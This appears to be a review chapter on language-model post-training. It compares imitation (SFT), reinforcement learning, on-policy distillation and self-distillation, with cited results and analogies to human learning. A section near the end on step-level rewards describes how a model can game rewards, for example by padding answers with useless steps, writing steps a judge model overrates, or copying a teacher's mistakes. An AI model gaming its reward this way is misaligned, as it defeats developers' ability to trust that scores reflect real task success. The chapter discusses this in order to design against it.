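Human novices also learn better with more support, and research on worked examples suggests that they need less as they improve. Bansal and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern. By 10 billion tokens, their model no longer needed SFT to do well on grade-school problems, but SFT still helped on competition problems. In people, too much support can also hold back advanced learners. The model's final pass@1 on grade-school problems showed no sign of this, although SFT did lower its scores on unrelated tests.

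People and models need support for only some of the same reasons. People who learn reaching movements from rewards alone need to hit the target early, just as GRPO needs an early success. But Sweller attributes the benefit of worked examples to novices' limited attention, and the formula for mixed groups includes no such limit.

People can also learn from failures that would give GRPO no training signal. For example, they can see which way a putt missed, or have a lesson after failing to solve a problem. The model therefore needs an early success more than a person does.

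## Can a model be given too much imitation?

Too many passes over the same SFT examples can raise a model's test score but reduce how much it gains from RL, so it ends up worse than a model that imitated less. Several research groups have found this, although the point at which it happens varies a lot, and one experiment found no harm.

One prediction from the comparison with human practice was that scores during guided practice are a misleading sign of later learning. The SFT loss is such a score. Pass@1 after SFT is measured on answers the model produces without help, but it can also be misleading.

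### Better after SFT, worse after RL

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models using SFT followed by GRPO, starting from Llama3-8B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Qwen3-4B. They varied the number of examples, the number of passes over them and the length of the solutions. They tested the models on seven sets of mathematics problems before and after RL, and ran RL at least four times for each version of SFT.

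In one comparison, eight passes over a set of examples gave a better score after SFT than two passes, but a visibly worse score after RL. Mistral's score after SFT rose with up to four passes, while its score after RL levelled off beyond two. SFT greatly improved Qwen3's score, but most versions of SFT followed by RL gave a lower final score than RL alone.

When Kang and colleagues kept the amount of training the same, two passes over half the examples usually gave better results than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

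The choice of examples could also make scores before RL misleading. Training on the shortest solutions raised scores quickly, probably because those solutions were close to what the model already wrote. After RL, however, these models did worse than models trained on randomly selected solutions.

In one set of Llama models, pass@1 after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in pass@1 after RL. Kang and colleagues therefore tested loss on examples held out from SFT and pass@64 as alternative predictors. The table shows how well each one ranked the models by their final scores, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

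| Predictor, measured after SFT | Llama, varying amount of SFT | Mistral, varying amount of SFT | Llama, varying examples | Mistral, varying examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.75 means that about one pair of models in five is in the wrong order, and 0.95 means about one pair in ten. So pass@1 is a fair guide, but a team using it to choose between two checkpoints would quite often pick the wrong one. Pass@64 probably does better because GRPO mostly makes a model reliable on questions it could already solve occasionally.

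The held-out loss is also a guided score, yet it closely tracked later gains from RL. This counts against part of the prediction, because guidance alone evidently doesn't make a score misleading. The loss becomes misleading when developers measure it on examples that the model has seen many times.

These correlations are less secure than "hundreds of models" suggests. Each is based on 10 to 17 versions of SFT, and Kang and colleagues used the best result from the repeated RL runs. They also left Qwen3 out of this analysis because its final scores were mostly close together, so they did not test the predictors on the model that benefited least from SFT.

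### Two passes against thirty-two

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, studied a more extreme case and examined the model's internals. They trained EvoLM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 100,000 mathematics examples, saved checkpoints after 2 and 32 passes through the data, and then applied the same RL training to both.

| Measure | After 2 passes | After 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
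| Loss on the SFT examples | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Entropy per token | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500, pass@1 | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| MATH-500, gap between pass@k and pass@1 | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| MATH-500, pass@1 after RL | 25.7 | 22.0 |
| Average of eight tests before RL | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Average of eight tests after RL | 17.0 | 14.9 |

The extra thirty passes raised pass@1 slightly, but the model solved fewer problems when it had several attempts, 27.0% instead of 30.5%, as its attempts became more alike. These percentages come from adding the gap to pass@1.

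Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and is zero when the model is certain. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 95.5% and 4.5% has an entropy of about 0.184. An entropy of 0.024 corresponds to probabilities of about 99.6% and 0.4%.

Suppose the likelier token leads to a wrong answer and the other to a right one. With eight rollouts per question, the number Liu and colleagues used, at least one would take the better token 31% of the time if its probability were 4.5%, but only 3% of the time if it were 0.4%. In the remaining groups, every answer would be wrong and GRPO would get no signal. Real models are nearly certain of most tokens and uncertain about only a few, so these averages are a simplification, but useful attempts are lost in the same way. Certainty does no harm on questions the model already gets right, but this model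 got 84% of its MATH-500 attempts wrong.

A lack of varied attempts may be only part of the problem. During RL, the model with 32 passes had much larger gradients than the other model, yet its weights moved less and its reward improved less. Large gradients can produce little movement if they keep changing direction, because the optimiser rescales each update and Liu and colleagues capped the size of the gradient. They describe the model as having lost plasticity, meaning it had become harder to improve through RL.

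Developers normally use far fewer than thirty-two passes; Chang and colleagues, for example, used three for SFT. Liu and colleagues also kept the learning rate constant and switched off weight decay, which normally restrains the growth of the weights, so that overtraining would have its full effect. The average of eight tests includes GPQA, on which both models scored well below chance before RL, so some of the later gain probably came from learning to answer in a readable form.

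A second experiment, on Qwen3-8B agents that handle customer requests, gave mixed results. After RL on retail tasks, the overtrained agent succeeded on 70.3% of them, compared with 78.3% for the moderately trained agent. The overtrained agent did better on airline tasks, which were not part of its training, succeeding on 19.9% compared with 16.1%. Liu and colleagues write that it trailed on both, which is inconsistent with their airline figures.

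### Moving the weights back

If SFT has pushed the weights too far, a simple remedy is to move them part of the way back. Liu and colleagues averaged the overtrained model with the base model:

```
new weight = α × weight after SFT + (1 − α) × weight in the base model
```

With α at 0.5, a weight that SFT had moved from 0.20 to 0.60 moves back to 0.40. After this averaging, RL brought the model to an average of 17.0, the same as the model with only two passes. When the neurons that contributed most to the overconfident predictions were also reset to their values in the base model, the final average rose to 17.5.

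Before RL, the repaired model scored 5.4, while the overtrained model it came from scored 10.0. After RL, the repaired model scored higher, which is the clearest reversal in any of these experiments.

The extra half point from resetting neurons is less convincing, because small changes in α had a larger effect. Five values between 0.4 and 0.6 gave final average scores from 15.8 to 17.0. Averaging also changes both the weights and the variety of the model's answers, so its success does not show which of the two had been limiting RL.

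### A softer target for imitation

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, tried to prevent the loss of variety instead of repairing it. Ordinary SFT pushes the probability of the expert's token towards 1 and every other token's towards 0. Their method multiplies the expert's token by a fixed factor and leaves the odds between the other tokens unchanged:

```
target(token) ∝ base probability × e^β   for the expert's token
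target(token) ∝ base probability         for every other token
```

Suppose the base model gives the expert's token a probability of 0.5 and two alternatives 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 2, the targets are 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. Training makes the expert's token more likely, but the model can still sample the alternatives, and the first remains more likely than the second. As β grows, the method approaches ordinary SFT.

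After six passes of SFT on 10,000 problems and then RL, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.6% on six reasoning tests with the softer target and 55.1% with ordinary SFT. The averages for Llama-3.1-8B were 39.1% and 34.1%.

Zhao and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the expert's token and spreads it evenly over all the others. This made the results worse. RL apparently benefits from alternatives that are plausible under the base model, not from randomness in general.

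They attribute this partly to the penalty that RL often includes for moving away from the model that SFT produced. If that model puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step, the penalty discourages almost any exploration. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues set the penalty to zero and still found that overtrained models gained less from RL.

Smaller reports have similar results. *SignalReasoner* (2026), on mathematics for wireless signals, found that the last SFT checkpoint was a noticeably worse starting point for RL than an earlier one, and attributes this to reduced entropy. Liu and colleagues also tested DFT, the modified form of SFT that left less room for RL to improve the model in *PriFT*. After 32 passes of DFT followed by RL, their model averaged 15.2, barely better than after ordinary SFT.

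### What imitation overwrites

SFT can also replace a general ability with a narrow habit. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested this with a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, the model was trained to answer with compass directions, then had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

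Chu and colleagues gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some SFT, then continued training it with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows percentage scores under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
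| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too steep to be a gradual decline in spatial skill. The model had probably learned to answer "north" or "east" whatever the prompt asked for. Every SFT example used the same rule, so the model could reduce its training loss without reading the rule.

RL was trained on the same single rule, which makes its improvement more impressive. But the gain in the card game depended on letting the model revise its answers after comments from a checker. RL improved the score under the changed rule by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one.

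When Chu and colleagues started RL from an overtrained checkpoint, the model kept applying the training rule, and its performance under the new rule did not recover. RL without any SFT also failed, because the base model gave rambling responses and the checker could not find the answers in them.

The paper's title claims more than later work supports. Yu and colleagues' survey cites one group that found SFT with varied prompts and written-out reasoning could generalise better than RL. Another group got better results on unfamiliar tasks by training on incorrect reasoning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) treats SFT's weaker generalisation as a data problem, and tries to narrow the gap in vision-language models by filtering the SFT examples. People who learn by watching also seem to need variety, since Buchanan and Dean's observers learned more when the demonstrations varied.

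SFT can also damage unrelated abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. They ran SFT and RL with dozens of different settings and compared models that had reached similar scores on the new task. The RL models did almost as well as before on six unrelated tests. The better the SFT models did on the new task, the more of their old abilities they lost.

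The proposed explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and RL finds one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model adds 17 and 26 correctly by rounding 60% of the time, correctly by carrying 10% of the time, and otherwise gets the sum wrong. RL can remove the wrong answers and keep the balance between the methods, which gives 86% rounding and 14% carrying. Imitating an expert who always carries gives 100% carrying. Both models are now always right, but they have moved by very different amounts. KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, gives:

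```
after RL:   log(1 / 0.7) ≈ 0.36
after SFT:  log(1 / 0.1) ≈ 2.30
```

KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier, whichever method was used, and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight changes explained only 34 to 58% in the classifier. This is a reason to doubt that large weight changes are harmful in themselves, though Shenfeld and colleagues measured what models forgot, while Liu and colleagues measured how well models learned afterwards.

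Imitation does not always cause more forgetting than RL. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train the classifier on the correct labels that required the smallest change in its predictions, it forgot less than it did with RL. SFT on answers written by an RL-trained model also caused no more forgetting than RL.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that SFT caused more forgetting than RL in language models. In a simplified simulation, however, SFT could cause less forgetting than RL when the model began with a single preferred kind of answer. RL caused less when the model began with several, which is probably closer to a real language model's situation. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet explain why a larger shift on one task disrupts others, and that they have not tested the largest models.

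### When long imitation does no harm

Developers who don't plan any RL may want many passes over the SFT data. In their survey, Yu and colleagues cite two groups who found that SFT for reasoning works much worse if it stops too soon. A third group found that scores on unfamiliar tasks fell at first and then recovered as SFT continued, so stopping at the low point would have made SFT look worse than it was. A fourth group saw the opposite, an early rise followed by a decline. Yu and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the groups used different test tasks.

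The effect of SFT also depends on the starting model. The survey describes a study of vision-language models in which SFT before RL helped weak models and could harm strong ones. Kang and colleagues' results with Qwen3 fit this pattern, which resembles the expertise reversal effect in people.

The most direct counterexample is Cheng and colleagues' model with two separate skills, which lost nothing in RL after nearly memorising its SFT examples. Its final loss was even lower than that of Liu and colleagues' overtrained model, and its entropy fell from 0.129 to 0.071 over the last 1,000 steps of SFT.

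Low entropy therefore doesn't always prevent learning. Cheng and colleagues also trained a model on 30% of the combined questions, and its entropy before RL, 0.072, was almost the same. RL then reduced its entropy only slightly, to 0.061, and did little to improve its answers. In the model with the separate skills, entropy fell to 0.029 as RL made it more accurate and more certain.

The difference probably comes from what the models had memorised. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, RL used a different kind of question from SFT, so the model had no memorised answer to give. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, SFT and RL covered the same kind of problem, so the model's habits from SFT determined the attempts it made during RL. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* fits this explanation less well, because the model there kept its habit even when the rule changed.

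*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) also suggests that the content of SFT matters more than the score it produces. Some agents imitated a narrow set of command-line skills, and others imitated a diverse set. The two groups scored about the same after SFT, but after identical RL, the agents with the diverse set scored much higher.

### Is this what happens to people?

Liu and colleagues' overtrained model showed its weakness only when it had to learn something further. It did slightly better than the other model when it answered without help, so dependence on feedback doesn't explain the weakness, and a retention test would not have detected it. The pattern still looks like the one motor-learning researchers warn about, in which good scores during training hide poor learning.

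Human learning from rewards is a closer comparison, because people who are told only whether they succeeded or failed also need to vary their attempts. Too much imitation training can leave a language model without that variety. People who keep failing can usually decide to try something else, but a model in standard RL varies its attempts only as much as its output probabilities allow.

Too much imitation is also easier to correct in a model than in a person, as long as someone checks for it before the RL run. Liu and colleagues moved their model's weights halfway back to an earlier state, which no coach can do with a golfer's skills. A developer can also save many checkpoints, measure pass@64 on each and start RL from the best one.

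## Is it the amount of feedback that matters, or whose attempts it corrects?

RL tends to preserve a model's old abilities better than SFT does, and it sometimes generalises better too. RL gives sparser feedback than SFT and trains the model on its own attempts, so either difference could be the reason. The first explanation would match textbooks on human learning, which credit less frequent feedback for better retention. The two differences could also have opposite effects, with sparser feedback slowing the model's learning and practice on its own attempts more than compensating.

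Experiments on feedback frequency in people avoid this problem because both groups make their own attempts. Comparing SFT with RL is more like comparing someone who watches an expert putt with someone who putts alone and hears only "in" or "missed". On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores every token of the learner's own attempts, allows fairer comparisons. So far, these suggest that more feedback usually helps and that it also matters whose attempts the feedback corrects, provided the teacher is good enough.

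### How errors compound in imitation

A model trained with teacher forcing first has to continue from its own mistakes at test time, a mismatch that researchers call exposure bias. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much harm it can do. Suppose a learner departs from the expert with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in situations that the expert would reach. If each bad step costs at most 1, then over T steps:

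```
imitation:  extra cost ≤ T² × ε
```

If a learner has a chance ε of making a mistake at each of T steps, its chance of making at least one is at most T × ε. A learner that never recovers from a mistake can lose up to T steps, so its expected loss is at most T² × ε steps. With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, that is 25 steps, or half the total.

That is a worst case, but errors can also spread badly in practice. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a model learns to predict each output from the correct previous output. The paper's formula for this example gives about 9.4 mistakes in 50 steps when ε is 0.01, compared with 0.5 if errors did not spread.

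Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to prevent this. The learner first imitates some expert demonstrations. It then acts by itself, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. Those labels join the original demonstrations, the learner trains on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. The expert can also take control for a shrinking share of the steps in later rounds, but the version without this help often worked best. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros. Apart from a constant that does not grow with T, its limit is:

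```
DAgger:  extra cost ≤ u × T × ε
```

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the limit falls from 25 to 0.5 for 50 steps, and from 100 to 1 for 100 steps.

The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε has a different meaning in the second formula. There it is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, which may be harder to keep at 1%. DAgger also helps only if the learner can recover from its mistakes. A golfer who misses can putt again from where the ball stopped, but a software agent that deletes the only copy of a file may have no good next step. In the worst case, u is as large as T and DAgger has no advantage.

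### When imitation avoids the problem

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the cost of imitation need not grow with T². They considered the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an attempt, instead of the chance at each step. A departure can cost at most T, so:

```
extra cost ≤ T × chance of departing from the expert anywhere
```

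With 50 steps and a 1% error rate per step, the chance of a departure is at most 50%, which gives the same limit of 25. The older analysis keeps the error rate at 1% as attempts get longer, so the chance of a departure also grows with T, which is why the limit grows with the square of T. Foster and colleagues proved that this chance does not have to grow. With the ordinary SFT loss, doubling the number of demonstrations halves their limit on the chance of a departure, however long the demonstrations are. If a learner has seen enough demonstrations to bring the chance down to 2%, the extra cost is at most 1 for 50 steps and 2 for 100.

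The proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the learner's network is able to reproduce the expert exactly, and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Under these conditions, no method in which the expert labels the learner's attempts can guarantee a better result for every problem.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to imitate experts at a simulated walking task and an Atari game. The gap between imitator and expert stayed about the same or shrank as episodes grew from 50 to 500 steps. But when a small language model had to close brackets in the right order, the gap widened as sequences got longer. They attributed the widening to longer sequences needing a more complex network, and found that the expert network's weights grew with sequence length.

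Language models often don't meet these conditions. A small model usually can't reproduce a much larger teacher exactly. If some error remains at every step no matter how much data the model is trained on, the quadratic growth can return. Teachers also sample their answers, so the same prompt can produce different ones. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed then grows with T², but this is also true for methods like DAgger, so sampling is not a reason to prefer them.

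Practice on one's own attempts can also help for reasons unrelated to length. In one of Foster and colleagues' constructed examples, the expert's first action follows a complicated pattern, but a simple second action can correct any mistake. An imitator has to learn the whole pattern, while a learner trained with DAgger only has to learn the correction. In another example, the expert also reports how good each possible action would be. This extra feedback makes learning far faster when it describes situations the learner reached, but doesn't help when it is attached to the expert's own attempts. The benefit of more feedback can therefore depend on whose attempts it covers, and a developer who adds signals to demonstrations may gain nothing.

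*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) also finds little theoretical difference on a single task between SFT and self-distillation, a form of on-policy distillation in which the model is its own teacher. It looks instead for a difference in what the model retains as it learns several tasks in turn. So theory alone does not settle whether developers should expect much from training a model on its own attempts.

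### More signals on the model's own attempts

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares RL with on-policy distillation, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained to imitate answers from stronger models. Scores are percentages.

| Training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of teachers' answers | 55.0 | 90.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
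| Then RL | 67.6 | 90.0 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computing time. Unlike SFT, both methods trained on the model's own attempts, so training on those attempts cannot explain why distillation did better. The 3.3-point rise in pass@64 on AIME 2024 amounts to only one of the test's 30 problems.

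Other things changed along with the amount of feedback, however. A stronger teacher model can convey methods that a right-or-wrong score cannot, and someone had already paid to train it. A golfer who improves faster with a coach than with a scorecard may be benefiting from the coach's knowledge rather than from more frequent feedback.

Thinking Machines Lab came closer to isolating the effect of the number of signals by using a teacher no larger than the learner. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter base model with RL for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy received a score on every token and reached the teacher's level in under 10 steps. The team estimates that distillation took 50 to 100 times less computation overall, partly because it also works with shorter attempts. But distillation only had to pass on a strategy that RL had already discovered,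 and the team itself describes RL as spending most of its computation on search. The experiment shows that dense feedback is an efficient way to teach a known strategy, but not that it would find one as quickly.

With dense feedback, a model also learned a surprising amount from one question. The team trained it on a single calculus problem for 20 steps, with 256 attempts at each step, and it approximately matched its teacher on AIME 2024. RL on one repeated question often leads a model to memorise the answer, but a teacher scores every choice in each attempt, so the model can learn more than the final answer.

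Another comparison used dense feedback throughout but changed whose attempts received it. After SFT on 400,000 questions, a model scored 60% on AIME 2024. Thinking Machines Lab estimated by extrapolation that reaching 70% through SFT would take about 2 million questions. On-policy distillation reached 70% with 9 to 30 times less computation, depending on whether the computation used to write the SFT answers is counted. Because the SFT figure is extrapolated and the SFT answers came from a different model than the distillation teacher, these figures are only a rough guide to the value of training on the model's own attempts.

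The attempts also have to come from the current model. When the team ran SFT on a model's own answers, the model got worse at following instructions. They suggest that each small batch differs by chance from the model's usual output, so the first updates move the model slightly and the stored answers no longer come from the current model.

### Using the model as its own teacher

Three research groups removed the stronger teacher in early 2026. In their methods, a developer runs the model's finished attempt through the same model again, this time with extra information in the prompt. The information might be a correct solution or an error message from a failed program. Each token then receives a score:

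```
advantage of a token = log π(token | question, extra information, text so far)
                     − log π(token | question, text so far)
```

This is the formula for on-policy distillation, with the better-informed copy of the model as the teacher. The learner's prompt never includes the extra information, so the learner does not practise with a hint that will later be removed.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) used error messages, failed tests and the model's own successful attempts as the extra information. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used written solutions to mathematics problems. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used expert demonstrations, which makes its method a direct alternative to SFT. The table gives percentage scores.

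| Experiment | Before training | SFT | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, 8B model (Hübotter and colleagues) | 27.9 | 42.7 | 41.2 | 48.8 |
| Competition mathematics, 8B model (Zhao and colleagues) | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 64.8 |
| Competition mathematics, 1.7B model (Zhao and colleagues) | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 43.4 |
| Facts about recent disasters, 7B model (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 0 | 80 | Not tested | 89 |
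| Medical questions, 7B model (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 31.2 | 23.5 | Not tested | 43.7 |

Self-distillation's lead over GRPO on competition mathematics is small for the larger model. The figures for both methods are the best of several checkpoints, and after 100 steps self-distillation scored 63.4, slightly below GRPO's best. But it needed much less computation. Zhao and colleagues used one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem for self-distillation, and eight attempts of up to about 16,000 tokens for GRPO. In more than half of GRPO's batches, every attempt at a question soon earned the same reward, which left the model nothing to learn from. With self-distillation, the model can still learn from such a question.

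Some of the SFT results are poor for reasons other than exposure bias. The mathematics solutions were concise, and imitating them shortened the model's reasoning. The medical answers contained no reasoning. In the medical experiment, SFT cut the average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, while self-distillation cut it to 4,180.

### Separating the two factors

Hübotter and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether the number of signals matters. They compared three versions of their method, all of which used the model's own attempts and the same kind of extra information. One scored about 100 possible tokens at each position in an attempt, another scored one token at each position, and the third averaged the scores into a single number for the whole attempt. The model did better with more detailed scores. Even the version with a single number beat GRPO, so some of the benefit came from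 what the feedback contained.

The content of the feedback can matter even when the number of scores per token stays the same. Training with only the program's output as extra information gave 39.9%, training with only a correct solution from one of the model's other attempts gave 42.6%, and using both gave 48.3%. Also showing the self-teacher the original attempt lowered the result to 44.5%, apparently because the self-teacher then tended to agree with what the model had already written.

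Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that extra feedback eventually stops helping. Scoring every possible token instead of only the one the learner wrote raised pass@8 from 82.1% to 84.1% on one mathematics competition and from 57.3% to 60.0% on another. But lengthening the learner's attempts from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens brought no consistent gain. Late in a long attempt, the teacher could mostly predict what the learner would write next, so the later scores added little.

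A test of whose attempts matter has to keep the teacher the same. Hübotter and colleagues therefore had the teacher, the model with the extra information, write answers, and ran SFT on the successful ones. SFT scored 42.7% in the table, against 48.8% for self-distillation, although it needed twice as many generated answers. SFT also gave less detailed feedback, because it trained on one chosen token at each position instead of a range of possible tokens.

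Shenfeld and colleagues addressed that difference in an experiment on software tool use. They trained one model to match the teacher's full set of probabilities on a fixed collection of the teacher's answers, and another to match them on the learner's current attempts. Training on the fixed collection worked better than ordinary SFT but worse than training on the learner's own attempts. This is the best evidence that the choice of attempts matters separately from the amount of feedback, though it comes from one task.

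Training a model on its own attempts also seems to protect what it already knows. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on three skills in turn, SFT on each new skill damaged the earlier ones, while self-distillation largely preserved them. This fits the explanation in *RL's Razor* that a model trained on its own attempts tends to find a solution close to what it already does. Thinking Machines Lab restored a model's lost abilities by using an earlier version of it as the teacher. Training partly on company documents had lowered the model's score for following instructions from 85% to 79%, and on-policy distillation raised it to 83% while the model kept its new knowledge.

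### When the teacher is the problem

Self-distillation depends on the model using the extra information well, and small models often can't. Hübotter and colleagues' method did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Shenfeld and colleagues' method did worse than SFT with 3 billion parameters, but beat it by four points with 7 billion and seven points with 14 billion. It also took about four times as long as SFT because the model had to generate attempts during training.

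Even a capable model does not always benefit from extra information. In science and tool-use tasks that returned only a right-or-wrong score, Hübotter and colleagues used successful attempts as the extra information for failed ones. Their method averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, but after five hours of training it was behind GRPO in three of ten comparisons.

A separate teacher can fail too. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the teacher must reason in a way compatible with the learner's and have abilities the learner has not already met in training, so a higher test score isn't enough. The same study recommends rescuing failing runs with a period of imitating the teacher's own answers. Developers of the Qwen models already use imitation before the on-policy stage, and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes imitating teachers' answers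 as the foundation for that stage.

Scores based only on the tokens a learner happens to write are also surprisingly brittle over long tasks, according to an April 2026 summary of *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*. One plausible reason is that after several thousand tokens of a weaker model's confused reasoning, the teacher is scoring text unlike anything it would write, so its probabilities may be a poor guide to the best next step.

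A learner can also pick up the wrong things from dense scores. Zhao and colleagues found that words such as reasoning connectives often produced larger differences between teacher and learner than mathematical tokens did. They had to cap each possible token's contribution to stop performance from collapsing. Shenfeld and colleagues' model sometimes began answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." when its prompt included no such text. It had picked up the habit from a teacher that had extra information, even though it had never practised with that information itself. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely fixed this.

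### Rewards for steps and rewards for answers

Developers can also make RL feedback denser by rewarding intermediate steps. If a model takes nine correct steps and then makes an arithmetic slip, a reward based only on the final answer penalises all ten steps equally. A reward for each step can reinforce the nine and discourage only the slip. Step rewards also provide a signal when every attempt at a hard question fails, and can penalise bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck.

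Reliable scores for the steps are hard to obtain. Zhao and colleagues describe collecting the labels as prohibitively expensive. Thinking Machines Lab calls RL with step-level rewards generally difficult, even though its own results suggest that such rewards could make training about ten times more efficient.

Step rewards also create ways to earn reward without solving the problem. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each valid step earns 0.1. A model that solves the problem in four steps earns 1.4 points, while one that writes twenty true but useless statements and never answers earns 2. A developer can avoid this by rewarding each step by how much it changes the estimated chance of success. If a step raises that chance from 25% to 90%, it earns 0.65, and if it lowers it to 2%, it loses 0.23. These rewards add up to the final estimate minus the first one, so padding earns nothing.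 But the estimates usually come from a trained judge model, and the model can still learn to write steps that the judge overrates.

Thinking Machines Lab describes the scores in on-policy distillation as "unhackable" because a high score always means the teacher would probably have written the same thing. This prevents a learner from earning high scores with padding that the teacher would never produce, but the learner can still earn them by copying the teacher's mistakes.

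### What this means for the two predictions

The evidence suggests that giving a model fewer signals does not by itself improve learning, contrary to what the guidance hypothesis would predict if it applied to models unchanged. In Hübotter and colleagues' comparison, the model learned least from a single averaged score. Averaging scores is not quite the same as removing them, and no one in these studies ran the most direct test, which would be to discard a random half of the token scores. But extra signals seemed useless only when attempts were lengthened, and even then they did no consistent harm. A developer has good reasons to score fewer tokens, such as saving computation or removing misleading scores, but protecting the model from dependence on feedback is not one of them.

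The prediction about practising on one's own errors has more support, since the same teacher was more useful when it scored the learner's attempts than when it supplied answers to copy. But that prediction was about recovering from mistakes, which final scores do not measure. A model trained on its own attempts might do better because it has learned to correct its mistakes, or because it has kept more of its earlier abilities and so makes fewer mistakes. Distinguishing these explanations would require directly testing how well each kind of model continues from a mistake.

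## Should imitation stop at a handover, fade out, or run alongside reinforcement?

For developers who already have good worked answers, the evidence currently favours finishing SFT before starting RL. Software bugs had weakened the SFT runs that mixed training was compared with, which accounts for much of the advantage that mixing appeared to have for about a year. Hints during RL address a separate problem, questions that a model keeps failing. They seem to work better when their influence shrinks as the model improves, though no one has shown that the gradual shrinking is what helps.

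The three designs differ in when the model sees someone else's work. Suppose a developer has a worked answer to 17 + 26. In a handover, the model imitates the whole answer during SFT and never sees it again. In a faded design, the model attempts the sum during RL with part of the answer already written, such as "7 + 6 = 13, write 3, carry 1", and is given less of the answer as training goes on. In mixed training, the model learns from the worked answer and its own attempts in the same updates.

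### Shrinking the hint

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *UFT*, designed a smooth path from imitation to reinforcement. Their runs last 500 steps. For the first 300, each question comes with the beginning of its solution, and the average share revealed follows a cosine curve:

```
share revealed at step t = 0.05 + 0.45 × (1 + cos(π × t / 300))
```

The share starts at 0.95, falls to 0.50 by step 150 and reaches 0.05 at step 300. After that, the model gets no hints. The number of sentences shown for each question is drawn from a binomial distribution with five trials and the share as the probability. The model sees all five sentences 77% of the time at a share of 0.95, and none 77% of the time at 0.05. The model then writes four continuations, which GRPO scores as usual. Shorter hints drop the later steps first, as in the faded algebra example, so the model practises finishing solutions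 before it has to start them.

The method also adds a small SFT term that makes the hint more probable. Training would reduce to SFT if the hint were always the full solution, and to ordinary RL if there were no hint.

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar proved that hints can greatly reduce the search for a solution. Suppose a solution takes ten steps with ten options at each, and only one path is right. In the worst case, a learner with no prior knowledge has to try at least 2.5 billion complete paths to reach a 50% success rate. If hints let some attempts start one step from the end, others two steps from the end, and so on, the learner can work out each step separately, and the number of attempts needed grows far more slowly as solutions get longer. But the version of the method in the proof picks the hint length at random throughout training and never fades the hints, so the proof doesn't show that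 fading them helps.

The table gives average percentage accuracy on nine tests. The random-hint column shows results for R³, an earlier method that varies the hint length at random throughout training.

| Model | SFT | RL | SFT then RL | RL with random hints | UFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.5 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.4 | 16.1 | 11.7 | 18.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.3 | 32.2 | 17.3 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
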